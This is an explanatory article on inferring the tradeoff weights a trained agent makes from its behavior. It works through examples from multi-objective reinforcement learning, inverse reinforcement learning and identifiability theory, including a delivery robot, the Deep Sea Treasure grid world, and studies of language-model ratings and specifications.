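# Inferring the tradeoffs a trained agent makes from its behavior

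## What a tradeoff weight is and why one would infer it from behavior

An agent, in artificial intelligence as in economics, is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. Most agents affect several things that matter to somebody, and they can seldom get the best of all of them at once. A driver who speeds up arrives sooner but runs a higher risk of a crash, so her choice of speed implies how much extra risk she will accept to save a minute, even if she has never thought about it that way. Economists estimate such tradeoffs from what people buy and do. They call this revealed preference, as opposed to the stated preference that people report when asked. Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related approach in machine learning, infers the reward an agent is optimizing from its observed behavior. Both approaches are now useful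 for studying trained agents, because the people who train a robot or a language model often do not know what tradeoffs it makes.

### A robot with two objectives

Suppose a delivery robot has four driving settings. Its owner cares about delivery time and undamaged parcels, and she has logged how each setting performed over a hundred deliveries.

| Setting | Hours saved | Parcels broken |
|---|---|---|
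| Slow | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| Medium, with hard braking | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 10 | 6 |

The robot's objectives are time and breakages, quantities that its behavior affects and that have different scales. We write r1 for the hours saved and r2 for minus the number of parcels broken, so that more is better on both. The log contains no conversion between hours and parcels, but we don't need one to see that medium speed is better than medium speed with hard braking, because it saves more time and breaks fewer parcels. An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Slow, medium and fast are Pareto-optimal, and medium with hard braking is not.

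Choosing among the three that remain takes a scalarization, a rule that turns the two numbers into one. The simplest is the weighted sum

w1·r1 + w2·r2

in which w1 and w2 are the tradeoff weights. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 2, slow scores 0, medium scores 6 − 4 = 2 and fast scores 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot drives at medium speed. The ratio w2/w1 is the exchange rate: this robot gives up two hours to keep one parcel whole. Weights of 10 and 20 would produce exactly the same behavior, which is why textbook definitions usually make the weights add up to 1. The units matter too. If the owner logs minutes instead of hours, w1 shrinks to 1/60 and nothing about the robot has changed, so a small weight on time is no evidence that the robot cares little about time.

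A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the agent's choices are the outcomes with the highest number. The weighted sum is one such function. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses "utility function" and "scalarisation function" interchangeably for a function from the vector of objectives to a number. Economists use "utility function" more broadly, for functions that may depend on anything about an outcome.

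Not every sensible preference fits a weighted sum. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe the owner of some mining equipment who can send it to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, although no pair of weights on the minerals would rank it first. That preference needs a nonlinear function, and with a nonlinear function, scoring each step and adding the scores no longer gives the same result as adding up the steps and scoring the total. In an example from the same survey, the score depends mostly on the worst shortfall from a target of three units on each objective. A step that yields (0, 3) and a step that yields (3, 0) together hit the target and score 0, but scored separately, they add up to −3.03.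 Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a reward at each step and adding the rewards up, so it cannot simply use such a function as its reward.

### Why the builders may not know the weights

An engineer who writes a reward by hand does write weights down. She may still have little idea what exchange rates they imply. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked some of these rates out for published driving rewards. They considered a car that stays parked, a car that arrives, and a car that crashes halfway, and looked for the probability p of arriving at which the gamble scores exactly as much as staying parked:

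G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. If staying parked scores 0, arriving 10 and crashing −90, then p is 0.9, and the reward tolerates one crash for every nine arrivals. Nine of the ten reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined closely allowed the calculation. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to the trip that ends in a crash than to staying parked. None demanded safer driving than the authors' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine came from a racing video game, where nobody needs to meet that standard. All eight research teams that described how they had arrived at their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably.

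These figures describe the rewards, not how the cars drive, and the relation between the two is not simple. Hayes and colleagues warn that an operator who wants twice the power output from a plant may not get it by doubling the weight on power. The delivery robot has the same problem. With w1 fixed at 1, it drives at medium speed for every w2 between 1 and 3, so tripling w2, the weight on parcels, may change nothing, while raising it slightly above 3 makes the robot crawl.

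Most language models learn part of their behavior from human ratings, without anyone setting the tradeoff weights directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score responses, developers fit a model to those judgments, and the language model trains on the resulting single number. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated what such ratings reward. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, ratings were most strongly associated with length, which the survey had not mentioned. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points. Words of caution, used as a proxy for safety, had a weight of 0.05 with a standard error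 of 0.16, although participants had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100. Neither number is an exact tradeoff weight. Counting cautious phrases was a poor measure of what participants perceived as safe, and participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, so some of the weight on length may belong to information. But a developer who trains on ratings like these gives length some weight without choosing to.

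Written principles leave a similar gap. A model specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave, may ask for helpfulness and honesty without giving a rate for trading one against the other. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude this leaves annotators, the people or models who judge responses. When two principles favor different responses, the annotator chooses between them, and only the choice enters the training data. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as a demand for a board presentation that promises 50% savings with no caveats. Twelve leading models of that year diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Even the five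 OpenAI models, which share one published specification, disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests after near-duplicates were removed. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to gaps and contradictions in the specification, but the models also differ in size and training, so disagreement alone does not show that the specification caused it.

Earlier still, a language model learns to predict text. The training signal at that stage has no term for brevity, honesty or safety, so any tradeoffs the model learns then come from the text it is trained on.

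Some developers want explicit weights. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes a system that scores a response separately on each of several principles and then combines the scores. Its weighted sum needs a number for every principle, and the initial numbers come from a statistical fit to human preferences, so even these weights have to be inferred from choices.

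### Choices with noise in them

Real agents do not choose the same way every time. A random utility model allows for this: choices are noisy, and the better option wins more often the larger its lead. The most common version is the logit formula,

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

where P(A over B) is the probability that the agent picks A when it could have B, U is the utility function, and β sets how strongly the difference in utility governs the choice. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip. If A leads by one unit of utility, the agent picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and as β grows without limit the agent always picks the better option.

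β can be low because U is incomplete, even if the agent is not careless. If the robot also avoids carpets but the analyst has left carpets out of U, its detours will look like noise.

The formula says that the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P), equals β times the difference in utility. With a weighted sum for U, that makes an exchange rate easy to compute. Suppose the robot picks medium over slow in 88% of trials and medium over fast in 88% as well. The log-odds are then about 2 in both cases. Medium differs from slow by 6 hours saved and 2 parcels broken, and from fast by 4 fewer hours and 4 fewer breakages, which gives

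6·βw1 − 2·βw2 = 2 and −4·βw1 + 4·βw2 = 2.

The solution is βw1 = 0.75 and βw2 = 1.25. The data can't separate β from the weights, since doubling β and halving both weights leaves every probability unchanged. But β cancels in the exchange rate, which is 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7 hours per parcel. If the robot had always picked medium, the owner could have concluded only that the rate was between one and three hours. The noise in the robot's choices gives a more precise estimate here, if the logit formula describes that noise correctly.

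*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula, fitting a Thurstonian model to the choices of language models. A Thurstonian model treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean and spread, so the agent's valuation can be precise for some outcomes and vague for others.

### Three questions about any estimate

Fitting software will return weights for almost any set of choices, so the weights alone prove little. The first question is whether any weights fit the behavior. If the robot's medium setting instead saved 4 hours and broke 3 parcels, it would still be Pareto-optimal, but it would beat slow only at an exchange rate below 4/3 hours per parcel, and fast only at a rate above 2. No weights would then rationalize a robot that always chooses medium, meaning that none would make the choice optimal. This is a numerical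 version of the mine owner's case. Such a failure rules out a weighted sum but not nonlinear utility functions. However, allowing a wider class of functions weakens the test, and if the utility function may depend on everything the agent ever did, some utility function fits any behavior.

The weights that fit may also not be unique. A weight is identifiable if unlimited observations of the behavior would narrow it to one value. If the robot always drives at medium speed in the original table, watching more deliveries would never narrow the one-to-three-hour range. The owner would have to offer it a new setting. Analysts remove the harmless ambiguity of scale by convention, for instance by making the weights add up to 1, but a range like the robot's reflects missing information.

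The last question is whether the weights hold in a new situation. The usual check is held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in the fitting that the fitted model predicts correctly. Chen and colleagues applied the weights they had estimated from opening responses to later turns of the same conversations, where participants compared two responses from a single model. The weights predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, against 50% for guessing. This was a hard test, because two responses from one model differ less than responses from different models, but the margin is small. The weight on length also varied with the subject and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics.

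### Acting as if, and computing

A good fit shows that an agent behaves as if it maximized one scalar, but not that it contains a mechanism that computes that scalar. One delivery robot might predict hours and breakages for each setting, multiply them by its weights, add the results, and choose the setting with the largest total. Another might have a single rule, "drive at medium speed", which its training happened to reinforce. The two robots behave the same on the owner's streets. If she adds a setting that saves 9 hours and breaks 2 parcels, the first robot switches to it and the second keeps driving at medium speed.

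Roijers and colleagues assume that the scalarization always takes place, even when it is "implicit and hidden" in a user's thinking. That is a reasonable premise for someone who designs a tool for the user, but it is what an analyst of trained agents needs to find out. The evidence has to come from inside the agent or from situations in which the two kinds of robot would behave differently. Mazeika and colleagues, who inferred exchange rates between human lives from GPT-4o's choices, also trained linear probes, simple statistical models that take a network's internal activations as input, to predict the fitted utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes came close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to the choices. So the activations carry information about what the model will prefer, but a probe cannot establish that the model uses this information when it chooses.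 That would require intervening on the activations and finding that the choices change to match.

### Why it matters

Some proposals for safer AI depend on agents that keep several objectives separate. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses a 2018 proposal by Vamplew and colleagues to give each aspect of what people want from a system its own entry in a vector of rewards. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot was trained on a single reward number, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected score by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the probability of running into the dog by 0.5%, and the owner could then dispute either the estimate or the tradeoff.

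There is a coherence argument that such separation will not last. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with its original option and less money. Training and competition should eliminate agents that lose in this way, so capable agents should end up with preferences that a single utility function can represent, whatever their designers kept separate. The argument depends partly on whether avoiding such losses also requires an agent to have a preference, or an exact indifference, between every two options. If it does not, a capable agent could leave some pairs unranked, and no single utility function could represent its preferences. The argument also concerns agents more capable than any yet studied, so today's behavior cannot settle it. Inconsistent tradeoffs can still be observed, though. If a robot gives up two hours for a parcel on Monday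 and ten minutes for the same parcel on Tuesday, and only the wording of the order has changed, it does not have one fixed exchange rate, and its owner cannot predict Tuesday's choice from Monday's log.

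## Deep Sea Treasure: how much one optimal choice reveals about the weights

Deep Sea Treasure is a small grid world for testing multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once. Vamplew and colleagues proposed it, and it has become one of the field's most popular benchmarks. A submarine starts at the surface beside the shore and moves one square at a time. Treasures lie on the sea floor, with the more valuable ones deeper and farther out. Every move takes one unit of time, and the dive ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. The objectives are to maximize treasure value and minimize time. Submarines that waste no moves differ only in which treasure they go for. According to *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021), the original problem is quite basic and does not always resemble practical ones. Its simplicity makes it a good place to start,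 because one can check by hand what a choice implies about the weights.

### One choice, many weights

Take an invented version with four treasures, worth 1, 8, 12 and 14, which lie 1, 3, 5 and 7 units of time away. Suppose the submarine scores each one as

value − c·time

and heads for the highest score. Here c is the exchange rate, the amount of treasure the submarine gives up to save one unit of time. An analyst who knows the map but not c sees the submarine take the treasure worth 12. That treasure must score at least as well as the one worth 8, so 12 − 5c ≥ 8 − 3c, and c is at most 2. It must also score at least as well as the one worth 14, so 12 − 5c ≥ 14 − 7c, and c is at least 1. The comparison with the treasure worth 1 only requires c to be at most 2.75, which adds nothing. So the analyst knows that c lies between 1 and 2, and no more than that.

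If the weights add up to 1, with w on value and 1 − w on time, then c = (1 − w)/w, and the same choice puts w between 1/3 and 1/2. Each of the other treasures has its own range.

| Treasure value | Time | Optimal when c is | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | above 3.5 | below 2/9 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 to 3.5 | 2/9 to 1/3 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 to 2 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| 14 | 7 | below 1 | above 1/2 |

The middle of the range depends on whether it is measured in c or w. The midpoint for c is 1.5, while the midpoint for w is 5/12, which corresponds to c = 1.4. The submarine's behavior doesn't favor either value, so an algorithm that outputs one weight estimate from data like these needs some rule for picking a point in the range. The width of the range also depends on which treasure the submarine takes. Taking the treasure worth 14 leaves half of all values of w possible, while taking the one worth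 8 leaves only a ninth.

The same thing happens with any number of objectives. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Write V(π) for the list of totals that policy π achieves on average, one entry per objective, and w for the list of weights. Then π is optimal when

w·V(π) ≥ w·V(π′) for every other policy π′

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Each of these inequalities cuts the space of weights along a flat boundary and keeps one side. The weights that survive all the cuts form a region with flat sides, and within it the agent's behavior does not change at all. Observing the policy identifies the region and nothing finer.

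*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same geometry for rewards that assign a separate number to each state-action pair. The list of totals becomes an occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The rewards that make an agent's occupancy measure optimal form a cone, since multiplying such a reward by a positive number leaves it in the set. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the numbers in each reward to add up to 1.

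### A sensible choice that no weights explain

Now add a fifth treasure, worth 9 and 4 units of time away. It is Pareto-optimal, because the treasure worth 8 is closer but less valuable and the treasure worth 12 is more valuable but farther. Suppose the submarine takes it. Then 9 − 4c ≥ 8 − 3c, so c is at most 1, and 9 − 4c ≥ 12 − 5c, so c is at least 3. No value of c satisfies both conditions, so no linear weight makes this choice optimal.

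This is because a submarine that tossed a coin between the treasures worth 8 and 12 would bring back 10 on average, in an average time of 4, which beats 9 in the same time. Under a weighted sum, the toss scores halfway between its two outcomes, so at least one of those treasures scores at least as well as the toss, and therefore better than the treasure worth 9. A Pareto-optimal option that loses to such a mixture under every set of weights is called unsupported. The mine owner's mixed site and the robot's altered medium setting, from the previous section, are also unsupported.

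Most treasures on the original map are unsupported. The map has ten treasures, worth from 1 to 124 and between 1 and 19 moves away, and their values rise slowly with distance at first and then steeply. Under a weighted sum, a submarine takes the nearest treasure if c is above about 6.8 and the farthest if it is below. It never takes any of the eight in between, so an analyst cannot fit linear weights to a submarine that dives for the treasure worth 50, however much data she collects.

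Whether choosing the treasure worth 9 is a mistake depends on whether the average result is what counts. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* discusses a traffic-signal controller, which runs repeatedly and is useful only if it routes traffic well consistently. Someone who judges it by its average results could let it alternate between settings. But a submarine that dives only once gets a single result, and its owner may have promised someone a treasure worth at least 9.

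The rule "reach value 9, then minimize time" explains the choice, because the treasures worth 9, 12 and 14 all qualify and the one worth 9 is the closest. A scalar utility function can also represent this rule. If the submarine scores each treasure as min(value, 9) − 0.1·time, the treasure worth 9 gets 8.6 and the runner-up, worth 12, gets 8.5. One could also describe the rule as a weighted sum whose weight on treasure drops to zero once the submarine has collected 9, but weights that may change with the context can be made to fit any behavior.

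The rule isn't unique either, since "Spend at most 4 units of time, then take the most valuable treasure in reach" leads to the same dive. To tell the two rules apart, the analyst can remove the fifth treasure. The submarine will then choose the treasure worth 12 if it requires a value of at least 9, or the one worth 8 if it limits its time to 4.

### Narrowing the range

The analyst can narrow the range of 1 to 2 found with the four original treasures by offering a new menu. For example, she could offer only the treasure worth 12 and a new one worth 15 that is 7 units of time away. These score equally at c = 1.5, so c is at least 1.5 if the submarine takes the nearer one and at most 1.5 if it takes the farther one. If she chooses each new pair to halve the remaining range, ten choices in total narrow it to a width of less than 0.001.

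She can also leave the treasures where they are and change the current. Suppose a current against the submarine doubles every travel time. A submarine with c between 1 and 1.75 then takes the treasure worth 8, and one with c between 1.75 and 2 takes the treasure worth 1. A current that halves every travel time would not help, because every submarine with c below 2 would take the treasure worth 14. Changing the dynamics helps only when a boundary between two policies falls within the range of c that is still possible.

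More observations never widen the range as long as they are all consistent with one reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback, such as a demonstration or a comparison of two runs, as the set of rewards that could have produced it, and keep only the rewards that belong to every set. Kim and colleagues show that a new demonstrator strictly shrinks the set if they take actions that nobody in the data has taken before while staying close enough to optimal.

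How much the leftover range matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict. A submarine offered 10 in 4 units of time or 13 in 5 takes the 13 whenever c is below 3, so knowing that c is between 1 and 2 is enough to predict its choice. If the options are 10 in 4 or 15 in 7, the submarine switches at c = 5/3, so the range is too wide to predict its choice. For someone who must choose on the agent's behalf in such a case, Lazzati and Metelli propose a cautious policy of picking the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Here the policy picks the 15, because it loses at most 1 point (if c is 2), while the 10 could lose 2 (if c is 1).

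Noisy choices can narrow the range to a point without any new treasure. Suppose the submarine follows the logit formula with a β that the analyst doesn't know, and she offers it the treasures in pairs. The submarine takes 12 over 8 in 62% of trials, which are log-odds of 0.5, and takes 14 over 12 in 38%, which are log-odds of −0.5. Then

β(4 − 2c) = 0.5 and β(2 − 2c) = −0.5.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2β = 1, so β = 0.5. Substituting this value back gives c = 1.5. The formula also implies that the submarine should choose 8 over 1 in 88% of trials, which the analyst can check.

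She should check it, because the estimate depends on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose a different submarine correctly identifies the better of two treasures but heads for the other one 38% of the time, however far apart their scores are. It would produce the same 62% and 38% for any c between 1 and 2, so its log-odds would contain no information about c beyond that range. On the third pair it would choose the 8 in only 62% of trials, which would show that its noise does not have the assumed form.

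Noise also makes an unsupported choice weaker evidence. With β = 0.5 and c = 1.5, a submarine offered all five treasures takes the one worth 9 on about 17% of dives, even though it scores them by a weighted sum. The analyst would have to reject either linear weights or the logit formula only if the submarine took that treasure more often than either the one worth 8 or the one worth 12.

### Rewards that no amount of data can tell apart

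So far the analyst has known that the submarine cares only about treasure and time. General inverse reinforcement learning doesn't assume this and lets every state or move have its own reward. This allows trivial solutions, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterized the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and they named degeneracy, meaning the large size of that set, as a key issue. As a heuristic, they suggested preferring the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals most clearly. In the four-treasure example, the treasure worth 12 leads the 8 by 4 − 2c and the 14 by 2c − 2, and the smaller of these leads is largest at c = 1.5. That is a reasonable way to break a tie, but the submarine's actual c might be 1.1.

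Noise does not remove this ambiguity when the reward can take any form. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. They consider maximum-entropy agents, which earn a bonus for keeping their choices random and end up choosing by a version of the logit formula. For such an agent, all the rewards that fit a policy have the form

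r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ·E[ν(s′)]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, s′ is the next state, E is the average over where the agent might land, and γ is the discount factor, by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. The function ν can be anything (apart from being zero at the end), and it turns out to be how much the agent values being in each state. So the analyst can make up any values for the states and compute a reward that explains the behavior perfectly.

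The difference between two rewards of this kind is an instance of potential shaping, which changes a reward R to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ attaches an arbitrary number to each state, and zero to any state where the run has ended. Let Φ be the submarine's depth, and take γ = 1 for simplicity. Under R′ the submarine earns an extra point for every square it descends, and pays all of those points back when it reaches a treasure. Over a full dive the bonuses cancel, whichever route it takes. An analyst who arrived at R′ could report that the submarine enjoys depth, and no dive would ever contradict her.

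In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what remains ambiguous about the reward function for each common kind of data. Their results assume unlimited data from an agent that follows the assumed model of choice.

| What the analyst observes | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
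| An optimal agent that sometimes takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An agent with logit noise and a known β | Potential shaping; redistribution over next states |
| Logit-noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behavior | Changes to the reward of impossible moves only |
| Logit-noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; changes for unreachable moves |
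| Exact preferences between gambles over complete runs | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete runs, and multiplication by a positive number |

Skalse and colleagues explain that noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones because, under the logit formula, the frequency of mistakes measures the difference in reward, as it did in the submarine example. They add that many other kinds of noise lack this property. In the rows for noisy agents, the scale is fixed only because β is known. If β is unknown, the scale is undetermined, as it was for the delivery robot.

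Redistributing reward over next states can change the expected reward when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose that at one spot a current carries the submarine left half the time and right half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right, so both lead to the same behavior. Where the current always runs left, the second gives twice as much reward as the first, and the old dives can't show which is correct. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old one's, a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly can have any expected value. The proof assumes that rewards may depend on where the agent lands. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that for agents with entropy-based noise, an analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if she observes the agent pursuing the same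 reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. To use the second method, she has to see the agent act in both environments.

### When the agent does not choose as assumed

All of these results depend on a behavioral model, an assumption about how the agent gets from its reward to its actions. Suppose the submarine's clock runs at half speed, so that a dive of 5 units seems to take 2.5. Its exchange rate c is 3 points per unit of time, and with an accurate clock it would take the treasure worth 8. With the slow clock, it scores each treasure as value − 3·(time/2) = value − 1.5·time and takes the one worth 12. An analyst who assumes the clock is accurate concludes that c lies between 1 and 2, although it is actually 3. Data from new menus, currents and noisy choices would not reveal the error, because a submarine with c = 1.5 and an accurate clock would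 behave the same way in every case.

Mistakes about the options have similar effects. If a rockfall has closed the route to the treasure worth 14 and the analyst doesn't know it, she will infer that c is at least 1 because the submarine didn't take a treasure it couldn't reach. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review earlier work in which errors about the set of options were catastrophic in some cases. They also cite experiments in which a wrong behavioral model led to large errors in the inferred reward, which shrank as the model improved. They think no realistic model of human behavior will ever be entirely free of error, so they ask how much error an inference can tolerate and derive exact conditions for the standard models.

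One response is to assume less about the noise. Kim and colleagues assume only that each demonstrator comes within some stated distance of the best possible score, and they keep every reward compatible with that. They construct cases in which two standard methods, one based on maximum entropy and one on ranking the demonstrators, have an error that never shrinks, even though the data would let their own method make its error as small as one likes. But the analyst has to choose the stated distance. In the submarine example, if the analyst allows a loss of up to 1 point, taking the treasure worth 12 implies only that c lies between 0.5 and 2.5. With the same allowance, taking the unsupported treasure worth 9 implies that c is exactly 2, and with a slightly smaller allowance, no value fits. Since no weights explain that choice, the precision comes entirely from the analyst's allowance.

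Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst can't infer both an agent's irrationality and its reward from behavior alone. They describe the agent as a reward paired with a planner, which turns rewards into policies and contains all of the agent's biases. The analyst knows the policy perfectly but sees nothing else. They first prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, since a planner may ignore its input. The policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward. They also use an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does for such an agent, the helper's loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some candidate reward.

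Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and they give three absurd examples that are nearly as short as any pair that fits the behavior. The first combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the observed policy. The second gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the agent takes, with a planner that picks the largest immediate reward. The third reverses both signs, so the agent's action gets a reward of -1 and the planner picks the smallest immediate reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to compute the policy, and each of these three needs little beyond the policy itself. A plausible account of a person is much longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

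That last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language to make the plausible account short. Their argument about sign reversal needs fewer assumptions. If an account fits the behavior, one can reverse its reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it has. The new account fits equally well and is only a few symbols longer. So a submarine that wants treasure and pursues it sensibly is hardly any simpler than one that hates treasure and always acts against its own interests, yet people readily choose the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what behavior is reasonable, and that observation alone cannot supply these "normative assumptions".

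Their theorems concern only behavior, and an analyst of a trained agent may have other evidence. She may know the algorithm and score used to train the submarine, and she may be able to inspect its internals and find that its clock is slow. That would settle the choice between c = 3 and c = 1.5. She would still be assuming that the submarine treats the reading she found as the time, but she can test this by changing the reading and watching where the submarine goes.

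### What knowing the objectives repairs

Much of the trouble goes away if the analyst knows the objectives in advance. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed that the expert's reward is a linear combination of known features. They had in mind tasks such as driving, where people can list what matters but can't easily say how much each thing matters. For the submarine, this assumption reduces the unknown reward from a number for every move to the single number c. It rules out a reward for "whatever the submarine does" and a bonus for depth, because neither is one of the features. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 eliminates the zero reward. Because treasure and time are the same things in new waters, the weights keep their meaning there, and the arbitrary predictions that came from redistribution disappear.

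Shehab and colleagues relax the assumption and look for the smallest set of features that can explain the policy. This is also a preference for simplicity, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument does not apply to it, because Shehab and colleagues fix the model of how the agent chooses and seek simplicity only in the reward.

Even with the right list of objectives, the analyst may not be able to recover every weight. Suppose the submarine's owner also cares about fuel, and every unit of time burns two units of it. Then a submarine with a penalty of 1.5 per unit of time and none for fuel behaves exactly like one with a penalty of 0.5 per unit of each. The analyst can estimate only the combined penalty for a unit of time with the engine running, until she finds a dive on which the submarine can drift with its engine off. The list may also be wrong. If the treasure worth 14 lies beside a reef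 and the submarine avoids damage, an analyst who left damage off the list will wrongly attribute its avoidance of that treasure to a higher penalty on time.

The slow clock also remains a possible explanation, since both explanations use the same two objectives. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the estimate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, starts from the point that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. Likewise, an analyst who only wants to predict which treasure the submarine will take next can use 1.5 and ignore the clock. But an owner who plans to repair the clock needs to know which explanation is right, because that determines whether the submarine will then keep diving for the 12 or turn back with the 8.

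## Recovering known weights from demonstrations

To test a method for inferring weights, researchers can train an agent on weights they choose, apply the method to the agent's behavior, and compare the estimate with the chosen weights. The estimate can be correct without equaling those weights, because a range of weights can lead to the same behavior. Most tests therefore check whether the estimate falls in that range, or whether an agent that uses it ends up with the same total for each objective as the original agent.

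### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Many of these methods build on Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an agent's average totals on the objectives determine its score under any weights. A learner that matches the demonstrator's totals therefore does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own weights, even if nobody ever finds out what those are. To find weights as well, one looks for a w whose optimal policy has the demonstrator's totals, V_E. One round of the search has four steps:

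1. Pick a weight vector w.
2. Train an agent by reinforcement learning on the reward w·r until its policy is close to optimal.
3. Run the policy and average its totals, V.
4. Stop if V matches V_E. Otherwise change w to shrink the gap and go back to step 2.

Methods differ mainly in how they change w. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, quote a rule from earlier work by Takayama and Arai:

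w_n ← w_n · B^−(V_n − V_E,n), where B = 1 + √(2 log k / N)

Here n indexes the objectives, k is the number of objectives, and N is the planned number of rounds. The weight on an objective grows if the learner's total for that objective is below the demonstrator's and shrinks if it is above.

The four treasures are worth 1, 8, 12 and 14 and lie 1, 3, 5 and 7 units of time away. A demonstrator dives for the 12, so its totals are 12 for value and −5 for time. If the search starts with a weight of 0.2 on value and 0.8 on time, and N is 100, then B is about 1.118. The best dive is then to the treasure worth 1, with totals of 1 and −1. The learner is 11 short on value and 4 ahead on time, so the rule multiplies the weight on value by about 3.4 and the weight on time by about 0.64. After rescaling, the weight on value is 0.57, which is too high because it makes the 14 the best dive. The next update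 lowers the weight to 0.46, which makes the 12 the best dive, and the search stops. The demonstrator's true weight on value could be anything from 1/3 to 1/2, and a different starting point could have produced a different answer in that range.

Even this tiny example required solving three reinforcement-learning problems. In a larger environment, each round requires training a neural network, and the whole search must be repeated for each new demonstrator.

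The search never ends if no linear weights explain the demonstration. Suppose the demonstrator takes the fifth treasure from the earlier example, which is worth 9 and is 4 units of time away, so its totals are 9 and −4. The rule raises the weight on value whenever the learner dives for the treasure worth 8, and lowers it whenever the learner dives for the one worth 12. The estimate hovers around 1/3, where the 8 and the 12 tie. This is inconvenient, but the analyst can take it as a sign that something is wrong with the weighted sum.

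### Training a network to run the problem backwards

Lu, Mannion and Mason avoid the repeated training with a method called dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI). They train one agent that can act on any weights, use it to generate examples, and then train a second network to infer the weights from the behavior.

The first agent receives a new weight vector at the start of each training episode, and its reward for that episode is the weighted sum under those weights. In small environments it keeps a separate table of action values for each weight vector on a grid. After each move it updates the table for the current weights by

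Q_w(s, a) ← Q_w(s, a) + α·(w·r + γ·max Q_w(s′, a′) − Q_w(s, a))

where α is a learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. In larger environments a single neural network replaces the tables and takes the weights as part of its input.

Lu and colleagues then run the trained agent on many weight vectors and record the totals it obtains with each. These pairs of weights and totals are the second network's training data, and they need no human labelling. The network has three hidden layers and learns to predict the weights from the totals by minimizing mean squared error. To infer a new demonstrator's weights, one averages the totals across its demonstrations and feeds the averages to this network, which takes less than a second.

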